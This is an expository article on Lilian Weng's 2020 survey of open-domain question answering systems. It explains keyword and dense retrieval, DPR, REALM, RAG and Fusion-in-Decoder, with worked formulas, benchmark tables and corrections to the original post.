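# Lilian Weng's "How to Build an Open-Domain Question Answering System?" (2020)

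## The October 2020 post and the task it describes

Lilian Weng's *How to Build an Open-Domain Question Answering System?* (2020) is a technical survey of methods for building software that answers factual questions on any subject. Weng, a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, published it on her personal blog, Lil'Log, on 29 October 2020. On 12 November 2020 she added an example of a language model answering questions through OpenAI's programming interface, then in beta. The survey covers systems that find relevant documents and copy the answer from them, systems that find documents and then write an answer in new words, and systems that answer from a language model alone, without consulting documents.

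### The author and the blog

Weng joined OpenAI in February 2018, according to *Lilian Weng*, her profile on the organisation-chart site The Org. In an interview with OpenAI, *The power of continuous learning* (2022), she said that she spent her first two and a half years there on the Robotics team, which taught a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube, and began to lead Applied AI Research at the start of 2021. The post falls roughly between the two jobs, in October 2020, the same month OpenAI gave up robotics research, according to a spokesperson in VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*. Weng left OpenAI in November 2024 and co-founded Thinking Machines Lab. She returned to OpenAI in July 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*.

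The blog is a personal project, which Weng describes on its front page, *Welcome to Lil’Log*, as learning notes that she has kept since 2017. She told OpenAI that she started it because she could no longer keep the papers she had read organized. Most entries are long literature surveys. The four earlier posts from 2020 take 24 to 36 minutes to read. Two cover reinforcement learning, one covers the Transformer family of neural networks, and one covers the automatic design of network architectures. Weng followed the question answering post with two more surveys about language, one on controllable text generation in January 2021 and one on toxic output in March. Her later survey, *Extrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs* (Weng, 2024), covers invented answers, a problem that the 2020 post mentions only briefly.

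### The task

Open-domain question answering means answering a factual question on any subject without being given a text that contains the answer. Weng's example asks what Albert Einstein won the Nobel Prize for, and the answer is the law of the photoelectric effect. If the system also received an article on why Einstein did not get the prize for relativity, which would very likely mention the photoelectric effect, the task would become reading comprehension, which means answering a question from a supplied passage.

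In reading comprehension, the system has to locate the answer in a given passage of a few hundred words, while an open-domain system must first find the right passage or answer without one. On the Einstein question, a system that relies on association alone could also easily give the wrong answer, relativity, because that is the theory most people connect with him.

Weng uses "open-domain" to mean that the relevant context is missing, although the term suggests breadth of subject. The terms "open-book" and "closed-book" describe what a system can consult when it answers. An open-book system has access to an external collection of documents, while a closed-book system has only what it learned in training.

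Weng also ranks questions by difficulty, using a three-level scale from Patrick Lewis and colleagues. At the easiest level, the system saw the same question during training and only has to repeat the answer. At the second, the question is new, but its answer was also the answer to a different training question. For example, "the law of the photoelectric effect" might have been the answer to a training question about Einstein's work of 1905. At the hardest level, the question is new and its answer was not the answer to any training question. Only correct answers at this level show that a system can go beyond its training examples.

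### Language models and embeddings

The versions of all three designs that interest Weng most use pretrained language models. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from the words around them. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of that learning, the network guesses hidden or upcoming words in an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, after each error. The right answers are already in the text, so nobody has to label anything. Weng had singled out this advantage in her January 2019 survey, *Generalized Language Models*, because it let researchers train on ever more text.

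Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training on examples of one task. For question answering, the examples might be questions paired with passages in which a person has marked the answer. The model keeps most of what it learned in pretraining and adapts it to the new task.

Most of these models are Transformers, networks in which every word's representation can draw on the other words in the text. BERT, which Google released in 2018, encodes text. It takes in a whole passage at once and produces a list of numbers for each word, based on the words on both sides of it, and another list for the passage as a whole. GPT-type models generate text one word at a time, each based on the words before it. Others, such as T5 and BART, combine an encoder with a generator. In the post, BERT-type models mostly find passages and mark the answers in them, while the generating models write answers.

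An encoder produces a list of numbers called an embedding. The simplest way to turn words into numbers is to give each distinct word its own place in a very long list, with a 1 in that place and 0 everywhere else, but this makes "prize" no closer to "award" than to "onion". An embedding is much shorter, and a network learns to give related texts similar numbers. The Einstein question and a passage on "the 1921 award in physics" could then score as close even though they share hardly any words.

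### The three designs

The first design pairs a retriever with a reader. The retriever searches a large collection and selects the passages most likely to contain the answer. For the Einstein question, it might return part of his biography and part of an article on the photoelectric effect. The reader then examines these passages and marks the start and end of the answer in one of them. Every answer therefore appears word for word in the collection, where a user can look it up. But if no retrieved passage contains the answer, the reader cannot give a correct one. Weng traces this framework to DrQA, a system that Danqi Chen and colleagues presented in 2017. The two parts can be trained separately or together, and much of the post covers attempts to train the retriever, including REALM and DPR.

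The second design keeps the same search step but replaces the reader with a generator, a language model that receives the question and the retrieved passages and writes the answer in its own words. It can combine evidence from several passages or give an answer that none of them states explicitly, but it can also write something that none of them supports. The best-known example in the post is a 2020 model named RAG, for retrieval-augmented generation, a name people later used for the whole approach.

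The third design is simple because it has no collection to store or search. A sufficiently large language model has absorbed many facts during pretraining, and it answers the Einstein question from its weights, with or without fine-tuning on other questions first. But nobody can trace an answer to a source passage, and changing a fact is hard because it has no specific location in the network. GPT-3, then a few months old, is the largest model Weng discusses under this heading.

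Researchers were comparing these designs in 2020. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition Systems Analyses and Lessons Learned* describes a contest, held at a machine learning conference that December, in which entrants had to answer open-domain questions within strict limits on disk space. The organisers set the limits to make teams choose between storing a large text collection and storing a large model.

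### Documents, test sets and scoring

An open-book system needs a collection of documents to search. DrQA used Wikipedia, and Weng notes that this became the default for later work. Wikipedia is broad, free to copy and mostly factual in tone. Developers usually split its articles into passages of about 100 words, which the system stores and retrieves individually.

Weng's appendix lists twenty datasets. Three of them carry most of the comparisons between systems:

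- **Natural Questions** consists of real queries that people typed into Google search. Annotators then found the answers in Wikipedia.
- **TriviaQA** has about 95,000 question-answer pairs by trivia enthusiasts, with evidence documents that its makers gathered separately.
- **SQuAD**, the Stanford dataset, has some 100,000 questions that paid workers wrote while looking at a Wikipedia passage. It began as a reading comprehension test, and open-domain researchers reuse it by withholding the passage.

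SQuAD is poorly suited to open-domain question answering. Weng quotes a warning from the 2019 paper on ORQA, an early system with a learned retriever, that SQuAD's questions come from only 536 documents, so a retriever can do well by learning which few documents tend to matter. Kenton Lee and colleagues, who built ORQA, advised others to stop using SQuAD to train and test complete open-domain systems.

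Several public datasets also have overlap between their training and test data. Lewis and colleagues found that 58–71% of test answers also occur in the training data, and that 28–34% of test questions have a paraphrased near-duplicate there. Several models did notably worse when the duplicates were removed. Weng reports this finding before she describes any system, and it is a good reason to read the scores that follow with some caution. A high score may partly reflect memory of the training questions, which is the easiest step on the scale of difficulty described above.

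The usual score is exact match, the share of questions for which the system's answer equals a reference answer after minor normalisation, such as ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. In a comparison that Weng reprints from Gautier Izacard and Edouard Grave, DrQA reaches 29.8% on the open-domain version of SQuAD, and a BERT-based system of 2019 reaches 53.0%. (In her account of DrQA, "exact match" means something else: a signal that tells the reader whether a word of the passage also occurs in the question.)

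Weng remarks that factual questions have objective answers, which makes systems simple to evaluate. This is only partly right. Exact match is easy to compute and needs no human judge, but it can mark a reasonable answer wrong. If the reference answer is "the law of the photoelectric effect", a system that returns "photoelectric effect" scores zero, as does one that returns "relativity", unless the dataset also lists the shorter form. Exact match suits a reader that copies short phrases better than a generator that may word a correct answer in many ways. The organisers of the EfficientQA contest also examined the entrants' answers to discuss how to evaluate the task.

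### Stated limits and the debt to Chen and Yih

Weng opens with a list of disclaimers. She assumes that the builder already has a powerful pretrained language model, and she concentrates on neural systems, especially Transformers. She leaves out structured knowledge bases such as Freebase and Wikidata, which store facts as entries linked by named relations instead of as prose. This excludes an older branch of the field, in which a system translates the question into a formal query and looks up the result. She considers only single questions, so a follow-up like "And in what year?" is out of scope. She also says she missed many papers from 2017 to 2019 on architectures designed for question answering. Her summary table compares twelve systems, half of them from 2020. The post covers the line of work that seemed most active that autumn, so a reader who wants the full history of the field needs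 other sources.

Weng's first reference is a tutorial on open-domain question answering that Danqi Chen of Princeton University and Scott Wen-tau Yih of Facebook AI Research gave on 5 July 2020 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Three of the post's sixteen figures come from their slides, one of them redrawn, and Weng credits each. Of her nineteen other references, eleven are on the reading list that Chen and Yih (2020) put online, and two more are in the bibliography of their tutorial abstract.

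Weng's arrangement is partly her own. The abstract of Chen and Yih's tutorial, *Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020), divides the field into two-stage systems with a conventional search engine, systems with a learned retriever, and systems with no retriever. The first two groups differ in how they search. Weng puts both under retriever-reader and makes a separate class for systems that generate their answers, so her main division among open-book systems is by how they produce the answer. That division has aged well, given how widely the name RAG has since spread. She also includes work that is not on the tutorial's reading list, such as Izacard and Grave's generator and the study of duplicate test questions. The tutorial plan was broader in other ways, covering several decades of the field's history (the reading list starts with a survey from 1965) and including a session on combining text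 with knowledge bases.

The presenters had a stake in the research they described. Chen led the work on DrQA, both presenters co-wrote DPR, and Yih co-wrote RAG. A survey that relies on their tutorial will naturally give their line of research a central place. That emphasis is easy to defend, because later systems did build on those three, but it is another reason not to treat the post as a neutral account of the field.

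There is little documented response to the post itself. The clearest example is a January 2021 repost, credited to lil-log (2021), which keeps Weng's English text under the Chinese title *如何构建开放域问答系统*.

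## Finding passages with keyword search and learned vectors

The retriever limits how many questions a retriever-reader system can get right. Weng describes both keyword search, which looks for texts that share words with the question, and dense retrieval, which ranks passages by comparing their embeddings with the question's.

### Keyword search

DrQA's retriever involves no machine learning. Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017), in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, had it treat the question and each of about five million Wikipedia articles as a bag of words, meaning a list of terms and counts that ignores where each term stands in the text. It weights every term by TF-IDF, short for term frequency times inverse document frequency. Their paper prints no formula, but Weng gives one:

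tf-idf(t, d) = log(1 + count of t in d) × log(number of documents ÷ number of documents that contain t)

The first factor rises slowly as a term is repeated. The second is large for rare terms and zero for a term that occurs in every document. Suppose "Einstein" occurs in 5,000 of five million articles and "win" in 500,000. In an article that contains each word three times, "Einstein" has a weight of 9.6 and "win" a weight of 3.2.

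DrQA's terms include bigrams, which are pairs of adjacent words such as "Nobel Prize", so they capture a little word order. To save memory, the software assigns each pair to one of 2^24 (about 16.8 million) numbered slots. It returns the five best articles. Weng calls the bigrams very helpful, but the results in the paper are uneven. On questions about films, bigrams raised the share of questions with the answer in those five articles from 54.4% to 70.3%. The share rose by less than two points on SQuAD, and it fell by one point on WebQuestions, a set of questions from Google's search suggestions. With bigrams, the retriever still beat Wikipedia's own search engine on all four datasets.

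Most later systems replaced plain TF-IDF with BM25, which Weng mentions only as a classic scoring function of the same family. BM25 keeps a weight for rarity and changes how repetition counts. In place of log(1 + count), its usual form has:

count × (k + 1) ÷ (count + k × (1 − b + b × length ÷ average length))

The parameter k controls how quickly further repetitions of a word stop adding to the score, and b controls how much BM25 penalizes long texts, which contain more words of every kind. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020), which introduced DPR, used k = 0.9 and b = 0.4. With those values, ten occurrences of a word in a text of average length count 1.74 times as much as one, and further occurrences can't raise that above 1.9. Under the TF-IDF formula above, ten occurrences count 3.5 times as much as one.

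The length of the stored text also affects results. Weng reports that BERTserini, a 2019 system that pairs BM25 with a BERT reader, worked better with paragraphs than with single sentences or whole articles. Another 2019 team gained 4% by cutting articles into overlapping 100-word passages. The overlap is meant to protect evidence that falls near a cut, but Karpukhin and colleagues found no advantage in it and used separate 100-word blocks.

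Keyword search fails when the question and the passage use different words for the same thing. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of someone asking who the bad guy in *The Lord of the Rings* is. The right passage names the actor who played the villain Sauron but doesn't contain the words "bad guy". Keyword search can also return the wrong passage because it shares words with the question. For a question about the body of water between England and Ireland, BM25's top result was a passage on cycling associations that mentions both places several times.

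### Dense retrieval and fast search

Dense retrieval uses two encoders, one for questions and one for passages. The score is the dot product of their outputs:

score(x, z) = E(x) · E(z)

Here x is the question, z is the passage, and each E is an encoder, one for questions and one for passages. To compute a dot product, the software multiplies each number in one embedding by the number in the same position in the other, then adds up the results. In DPR each embedding has 768 numbers.

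Separate encoders let the builder compute all the passage embeddings in advance, because they do not depend on the question. Karpukhin and colleagues did this for 21 million Wikipedia passages, whose embeddings take up about 65 gigabytes at four bytes per number. When a question arrives, only the question encoder has to run. A single network that read the question and passage together could compare them more closely, but it would have to run once per passage for every new question.

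The system must then find the passages with the highest dot products, a task called maximum inner product search ("inner product" is another term for dot product). Checking all 21 million passages gives the exact result but is slow. Approximate methods skip most of the comparisons and occasionally miss a good passage. Weng lists a few such methods along with FAISS, a software library from Facebook. Karpukhin and colleagues used FAISS with an HNSW index, which links each embedding to others near it so that a search can move from neighbour to neighbour towards the question's embedding.

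On one server, this setup handled 995 questions per second and returned 100 passages for each. BM25 handled 23.7 per second, but the two speeds are not directly comparable because the BM25 figure is for a single processor thread reading its index from a file. The keyword index took about half an hour to build, while DPR needed 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors to embed the passages and another 8.5 hours to index them.

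In June 2023 Weng returned to this kind of search in a post on AI agents, programs in which a language model plans its own steps and uses tools. Because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, the agent Weng describes stores further information as embeddings in an external database, its long-term memory, and retrieves it by maximum inner product search. The post explains five search methods. It presents HNSW and FAISS as separate algorithms, although FAISS is a library that offers HNSW as one option, as DPR's setup shows.

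Weng also describes a 2019 system, DenSPI, that stores a vector for every phrase in Wikipedia up to a set length and returns the best match as the answer, without using a reader. Each vector has a dense part for meaning and a part with about 16 million numbers, nearly all zero, that records exact word pairs. The design makes searching fast, but its index is far larger than one of passages.

### Three ways to train the retriever

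ORQA, REALM and DPR all score passages with a dot product of BERT embeddings. They differ mainly in how their makers trained the encoders.

**ORQA** starts by training its retriever on the inverse cloze task, in which the model receives a sentence and picks out the passage it came from among the passages in its training batch. This reverses the ordinary cloze task, in which a model fills in missing text from its context. The sentence stands in for a question and the passage for its evidence, so any collection of text supplies examples without human labelling. Kenton Lee and colleagues then froze the passage encoder, which let them build the index once, and trained the question encoder and reader together on question-answer pairs. Early in training, the retriever's top five passages often lacked the answer, so Lee and colleagues also trained the retriever on its top 5,000.

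ORQA reached 33.3% exact match on Natural Questions, compared with 26.5% for BM25 with a BERT reader, but it did worse than that baseline on TriviaQA and SQuAD. Karpukhin and colleagues doubted that ordinary sentences are good substitutes for questions, and pointed out that ORQA's passage encoder is never trained on real questions.

**REALM** begins with the same task but adds a longer stage of pretraining. Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, hid a name or date in a sentence and had the system retrieve passages that might help a language model fill the gap. Names and dates suit this purpose because they usually require knowledge of the world, whereas grammar alone is often enough to guess a word like "of". The probability of the correct filling y for a sentence x is

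p(y | x) = sum over passages z of p(y | x, z) × p(z | x)

where p(z | x) comes from the retriever and p(y | x, z) from the language model. In practice the sum covers eight candidates. One of them is an empty document, for gaps that need no outside help. Training raises a passage's score if the correct filling is more probable with that passage than it is on average over the candidates, and lowers the score otherwise. Nobody has to mark which passages are relevant.

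In one example, the missing word is "Fermat" in a sentence saying that an equilateral triangle is easy to construct because 3 is a Fermat prime. BERT alone gives that word a probability of about one in a hundred trillion. With a retrieved passage about 257, another Fermat prime, the probability is close to 1. The average over all eight candidate passages is 0.129, so this passage's score goes up because it predicts the word better than average.

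Because this training also changes the passage encoder, the stored embeddings go out of date. Guu and colleagues ran a second process that re-embedded all 13 million passages in the background and delivered a new index about every 500 steps. Their tests on the Natural Questions development set, a portion of the data for comparing versions of a system, show how much the two choices mattered:

- The full system scored 38.2% exact match, and ORQA scored 31.3%.
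- Hiding random stretches of text instead of names and dates gave 35.3%, and hiding random single tokens (words or parts of words) gave 32.3%.
- Refreshing the index one-thirtieth as often gave 28.7%, which is worse than ORQA.

Guu and colleagues built REALM's index once for fine-tuning and left the passage encoder unchanged during that stage, though Weng's account could suggest that re-indexing continues. REALM's best test score on Natural Questions was 40.4%, which probably understates the method. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models*, a 2022 survey, reports that researchers retuned REALM with changes that included larger batches and more passages for the reader. They found that Guu and colleagues had not fine-tuned it enough.

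**DPR** has the simplest training method. Karpukhin and colleagues trained two ordinary BERT networks directly on questions paired with passages that answer them, using about 59,000 pairs for Natural Questions. For datasets that supply no suitable passage, such as TriviaQA, they used the highest-ranked passage containing the answer from BM25, the keyword search method that DPR was meant to replace.

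For each question, the training compares one right passage with several wrong ones, or negatives:

loss = −log( exp(score of the right passage) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all the passages )

Suppose the right passage scores 3 and two wrong ones score 1 and 0. The exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 23.80. The right passage has a probability of 20.09 ÷ 23.80 = 0.84, and the loss is −log 0.84 = 0.17. Training adjusts both encoders to reduce the loss by raising the right passage's score relative to the others.

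The choice of negatives mattered a great deal. Karpukhin and colleagues trained on batches of 128 questions and, for each question, used the right passages for the other 127 as negatives. These in-batch negatives need almost no extra computation, because the encoder has already processed them. The researchers also added a hard negative for each question, a passage that BM25 ranks highly but that does not contain the answer. Such a passage shares many words with the question, so word overlap is not enough to tell it from the right one.

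Weng names the best combination of negatives but gives no figures. Karpukhin and colleagues measured top-20 accuracy, the share of questions with the answer in at least one of the first 20 passages, on the Natural Questions development set. With seven separately drawn negatives per question, all three kinds of negative they tried scored between 63% and 65%. Seven in-batch negatives gave 69.1%, and 127 gave 73.0%. Adding one hard negative per question raised this to 78.0%. In a comparison with smaller batches, a second hard negative did not help.

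### Where DPR belongs

Weng mistakenly classes DPR as end-to-end. She discusses it in a section on "End-to-end Joint Training" and marks it "Yes" in the end-to-end column of her summary table. But Karpukhin and colleagues trained the reader separately, and Weng herself writes that DPR trains the encoders for retrieval only.

They did try joint training as a side experiment, with the passage encoder frozen. Their main text presents separate training as the better method, but their appendix reports 39.8% exact match on the development set for both.

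### DPR against BM25

Karpukhin and colleagues trained a separate DPR retriever for each dataset and reported that it beat BM25 on four of the five test sets. On Natural Questions, top-20 accuracy was 78.4% for DPR and 59.1% for BM25. DPR also led by 9 to 18 points on TriviaQA, WebQuestions and CuratedTREC, which contains questions from an older series of research contests. On SQuAD, DPR scored 63.2% and BM25 scored 68.8%, probably because SQuAD's questions reuse many words from their passages. Better retrieval also led to better answers. With the same type of reader, exact match on Natural Questions was 41.5% with DPR and 32.6% with BM25.

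DPR tends to handle rare names poorly. For a question about who plays Thoros of Myr in *Game of Thrones*, BM25 found a passage that names the actor, while DPR returned the biography of a Norwegian actor who had played the explorer Thor Heyerdahl.

Weng cautions that neural retrieval is not necessarily better than classic retrieval, and cites an essay by Jimmy Lin about comparisons with weak baselines. Lin was also on the team that found this problem in the DPR paper. *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2021) used DPR's published models and rewrote the rest of the software. It reproduced DPR's scores almost exactly, but on every dataset BM25 scored higher than the original paper had reported, by nearly seven points on average. The table gives top-20 accuracy in per cent for the version of DPR trained on four of the datasets together, without SQuAD. "Combined"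 means a weighted sum of the BM25 and DPR scores.

| Dataset | BM25, original | BM25, replication | DPR, replication | Combined, original | Combined, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 59.1 | 62.9 | 79.5 | 78.0 | 82.6 |
| TriviaQA | 66.9 | 76.4 | 78.9 | 79.9 | 82.6 |
| WebQuestions | 55.0 | 62.4 | 75.0 | 74.7 | 77.1 |
| CuratedTREC | 70.9 | 80.7 | 88.8 | 88.5 | 90.1 |
| SQuAD | 68.8 | 71.1 | 52.0 | 66.2 | 75.1 |

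In the replication by Ma and colleagues, DPR's lead over BM25 on TriviaQA shrinks from about 12 points to 2.5. They could not explain why the original BM25 scores were low, because the code for them was never public. Karpukhin and colleagues had found that adding BM25 to DPR often lowered accuracy, but Ma and colleagues found gains on all five datasets. BM25 and DPR return very different passages, and on Natural Questions only about 6% of the passages in their two top-20 lists combined appeared in both.

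### Beyond Wikipedia questions

The datasets in the table all use short factual questions that can be answered from Wikipedia. *BEIR* (2021) tested ten retrieval systems on 18 datasets from many fields, without training them on each field first. BM25 was a robust baseline, and dense retrievers often did worse than other approaches. The best average results came from slower systems that compare the question and document in more detail. Someone building a system in 2021 for an unusual document collection, with no training questions, had good reason to start with BM25.

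Dense retrievers have since improved. In *The Fusion Tax*, Chauhan and Agarwal (2026) compared BM25 with five encoders on seven of the BEIR datasets. They scored each method from 0 to 1, with higher scores when relevant documents ranked nearer the top of the first ten results. A small encoder from the 2021 generation scored below BM25 on three datasets. A slightly larger one from 2023, with 33 million weights, beat BM25 on all seven, though only by 0.666 to 0.656 on a collection of COVID-19 research.

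Other recent work suggests that better training cannot remove every weakness of dense retrieval. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how long an embedding must be if, for every possible set of k documents out of n, some question is to retrieve exactly that set. Suppose the right documents must outscore the wrong ones by at least 2γ, with every embedding scaled to length 1. Then the number of dimensions d, which is how many numbers each embedding contains, must satisfy

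d ≥ log(number of possible sets) ÷ log(1 + 1/γ)

Each set of documents needs its own question embedding. These embeddings must lie at least 2γ apart, and a space of d dimensions can hold only a limited number of them. For a million documents and γ = 0.1, the minimum is 12 dimensions for sets of two, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000.

The requirements are higher in practice. Weller and colleagues also tested embeddings without any text, adjusting them directly to fit the right answers. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimate that 768 dimensions can cover every pair among about 1.7 million documents. DPR has 768 dimensions and 21 million passages, so by that estimate it could never return some pairs together. This hardly matters for the Einstein question, which needs only one good passage, but it matters more for requests that join unrelated conditions, such as one for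 novels that either date from 1849 or are by George Sand.

To test real models, Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a set of 50,000 short documents about invented people and what they like. Each of its 1,000 questions asks who likes a certain thing and has two correct documents. Leading embedding models struggled to find even 20% of the correct documents in their top 100 results, while BM25 was nearly perfect. The test favors BM25 because the question and document use the same word for the thing. When the researchers put synonyms into a 46-document version, BM25's score dropped by more than 89%, while one strong embedding model's score dropped by 39%.

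The mathematical limit does not fully explain these failures. Hand-set embeddings can solve the 46-document version in 12 dimensions, yet models with thousands of dimensions could not solve it. Part of the difficulty must come from learning to turn a question into the right embedding. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) examines this gap between what is geometrically possible and what trained encoders achieve.

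Since the two methods fail on different questions, many software guides now recommend running both and merging the results. Chauhan and Agarwal tested this on seven datasets, comparing results for individual queries as well as averages. A weighted sum of the two methods' scores, with 70% of the weight on the dense score, beat dense retrieval alone on average in all seven datasets. But it gave a worse ranking on 8–21% of queries, and larger encoders did not eliminate such losses. The merging method that most guides recommend, which uses only each document's rank in the two lists, did worse on average than dense retrieval alone in five of the seven datasets.

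The weighted sum mainly worsened the order of the results, and it pushed relevant documents out of the top ten on only 1–7% of queries. A reader that examines every retrieved passage may therefore be little affected, but Chauhan and Agarwal measured only the search results, not the answers.

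## Turning passages into an answer with readers and generators

Once the retriever has supplied passages, either a reader or a generator has to turn them into an answer.

### Marking the answer

An extractive reader gives every token in a passage two probabilities, one that the answer starts there and one that it ends there. It scores each span of consecutive tokens by multiplying the first token's start probability by the last token's end probability, and it returns the highest-scoring span as the answer.

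Suppose a passage contains the words "for the law of the photoelectric effect". The reader might give the first "the" a start probability of 0.6, "photoelectric" a start probability of 0.3, and "effect" an end probability of 0.9. "The law of the photoelectric effect" then scores 0.54 and "photoelectric effect" scores 0.27, so the reader returns the longer phrase.

DrQA computes these probabilities with an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. Its designers had to build much of the comparison between question and passage by hand. The network receives each passage word as a word embedding plus several extra signals, such as its part of speech, whether it belongs to a name, and whether it also occurs in the question. Another signal is an average of the question's word embeddings, weighted toward words close in meaning to the passage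 word. DrQA considers only spans that end at most 15 positions after they start.

A BERT reader needs none of these signals, because the question and the passage go into the network together and the embedding of each passage word already reflects the question. Fine-tuning adds only two sets of weights, which turn each embedding into a start score and an end score. Multi-passage BERT (2019) found that an extra component for matching the question with the passage was not critical. Weng suggests that BERT's attention layers already do this matching.

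### Comparing spans from different passages

The original BERT reader converts its raw scores into probabilities one passage at a time. It uses the same calculation as DPR's training loss, but sums over a single passage, so the probabilities within each passage add up to 1. This works when the passage is known to contain the answer, but it can fail badly with several retrieved passages, where the best phrase in an irrelevant passage may get a high probability only because the other phrases in that passage score lower.

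For simplicity, suppose the reader scores whole spans. A passage on the photoelectric effect has two plausible spans with raw scores of 8 and 7, and a passage on relativity has two weak ones with scores of 2 and −1. If the reader normalises scores within each passage, the best span in the first gets 0.73 and the best in the second gets 0.95, so the system answers "relativity". If it normalises all four scores together, the best photoelectric span still gets 0.73, but the best relativity span drops to 0.002.

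Multi-passage BERT normalises over all the retrieved passages in this way. Izacard and Grave trace the idea to a 2018 paper by Christopher Clark and Matt Gardner. BERTserini leaves out the normalisation and compares raw scores, which it combines with the BM25 score in a weighted sum. Weng makes a slip in describing BERTserini's reader score. She multiplies the probability that a token starts the answer by the probability that the same token ends it, which would allow only one-word answers.

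Multi-passage BERT has a second BERT model that ranks the retrieved passages by reading each one together with the question. This ranker added about 2%.

Both systems leave the retriever unchanged. R^3, an earlier system from 2017, trains a passage ranker together with the reader. The ranker samples one passage from the results of a keyword search, and the reader extracts an answer from it. The ranker then receives a reward of 2 for an exact answer, a smaller reward for a partial match and −1 for a miss. R^3 uses rewards because sampling is a discrete choice, so the reader's error can't be backpropagated through it. (The formula in lil-log's copy of the post reverses the condition for a partial match, applying it when the extracted and correct answers share no words.) ORQA, REALM and RAG avoid the problem by adding up probabilities over several passages.

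### The RAG model

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, May 2020) replaced the reader with a generator. The system uses DPR's trained encoders to find passages and BART-large, a model with 400 million weights, to write the answer. BART receives the question joined to one passage and gives a probability for each possible next token. The system repeats this for every retrieved passage (five or ten during training) and combines the probabilities.

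RAG is trained on question-answer pairs to minimize −log p(answer | question), without labels for the correct passage, although its DPR retriever had already been trained on labeled passages. Training updates BART and the question encoder but keeps the passage encoder frozen, so the index remains valid. Lewis and colleagues got strong results this way, without the repeated re-indexing that REALM needs.

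There are two versions, which combine the passages differently. For a question x, passages z and an answer y made up of tokens y1, y2 and so on:

RAG-Sequence: p(y | x) = sum over z of [ p(z | x) × product over i of p(yi | x, z, earlier tokens) ]

RAG-Token: p(y | x) = product over i of [ sum over z of p(z | x) × p(yi | x, z, earlier tokens) ]

Here p(z | x) is the weight the retriever gives a passage. Suppose two passages have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the answer has two tokens. BART gives these tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 with the first passage, and 0.2 and 0.8 with the second.

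RAG-Sequence: 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.118

RAG-Token: (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) × (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.236

RAG-Sequence gives the lower figure because it scores the whole answer against one passage at a time, and each passage makes one of the tokens improbable. RAG-Token averages over the passages separately for each token, so the first passage can support the first token and the second passage can support the second token. RAG-Sequence gives the higher figure when one passage supports the whole answer. If the first passage gives the two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the second gives them 0.2 and 0.1, RAG-Sequence yields 0.44 and RAG-Token yields 0.32.

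RAG-Token therefore suits text that draws on several sources. Lewis and colleagues had it write a *Jeopardy!* quiz-show clue about Ernest Hemingway. One passage had the most weight when the model began the title *The Sun Also Rises*, and another when it began *A Farewell to Arms*. After the first token of each title, the weights evened out, and BART alone could complete the titles from what it had learned in training. But because RAG-Token can draw on a different passage for each token, it could also combine parts of two different answers into one that neither passage supports.

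Weng gives both formulas correctly but misdescribes how RAG-Sequence picks its answer. In her account, the system searches for a good answer with each passage and keeps the one that scores best with its own passage. RAG-Sequence actually collects the candidates from all passages, scores each candidate with every passage, and adds up the weighted scores. The two procedures can give different answers. Suppose two passages have equal weight. The first gives answer A a probability of 0.5 and answer C 0.45, and the second gives B 0.5 and C 0.45. Weng's procedure returns A or B. Summing gives C 0.45, while A and B can't get more than 0.275, so RAG-Sequence returns C. A faster version skips the extra scoring and assigns a candidate zero probability for any passage whose search did not produce it.

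RAG-Sequence reached 44.5% exact match on Natural Questions, against 41.5% for DPR with its extractive reader. But DPR led by 57.9% to 56.8% on the standard TriviaQA test set, so Weng is too broad in repeating the RAG paper's claim that free generation outperforms extraction. When no retrieved passage contains the answer, an extractive reader must fail, but RAG still answered 11.8% of such Natural Questions items correctly. Some of these answers may have come from clues in the passages, and others from what BART had memorised.

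### Fusion-in-Decoder and the 2020 scores

In RAG, the generator computes each probability using only one passage. Fusion-in-Decoder, which Izacard and Grave published in July 2020, instead lets the generator use all the passages together. It uses T5, whose encoder processes each passage separately, along with the passage's title and the question. The decoder, which writes the answer, then draws on the embeddings of all the passages as it chooses each token, so it can compare them.

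Encoding the passages separately also saves computation. A Transformer encoder compares every token with every other, so encoding 100 passages as one long text would take about 10,000 times as many comparisons as encoding a single passage, while encoding them separately takes only 100 times as many.

This let Izacard and Grave use 100 passages per question. Going from 10 passages to 100 raised exact match by 3.5 points on Natural Questions and 6 points on TriviaQA. They noted that most extractive models peak at about 10 to 20 passages. Training on 100 passages took 425 GPU hours for Natural Questions. Training on fewer and finishing with a short round on 100 took 147 hours and lowered exact match by half a point.

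Weng ends her survey with their comparison of systems. The version here leaves out four systems that her post does not discuss. Scores are exact-match percentages. TriviaQA has two test sets.

| System | Source of the answer | Natural Questions | TriviaQA, open | TriviaQA, hidden | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQA | Reader | – | – | – | 29.8 |
| Multi-passage BERT | Reader | – | – | – | 53.0 |
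| ORQA | Reader | 31.3 | 45.1 | – | 20.2 |
| REALM | Reader | 40.4 | – | – | – |
| DPR | Reader | 41.5 | 57.9 | – | 36.7 |
| RAG | Generator | 44.5 | 56.1 | 68.0 | – |
| T5 | Model alone | 36.6 | – | 60.5 | – |
| GPT-3 | Model alone | 29.9 | – | 71.2 | – |
| Fusion-in-Decoder, base | Generator | 48.2 | 65.0 | 77.1 | 53.4 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder, large | Generator | 51.4 | 67.6 | 80.1 | 56.7 |

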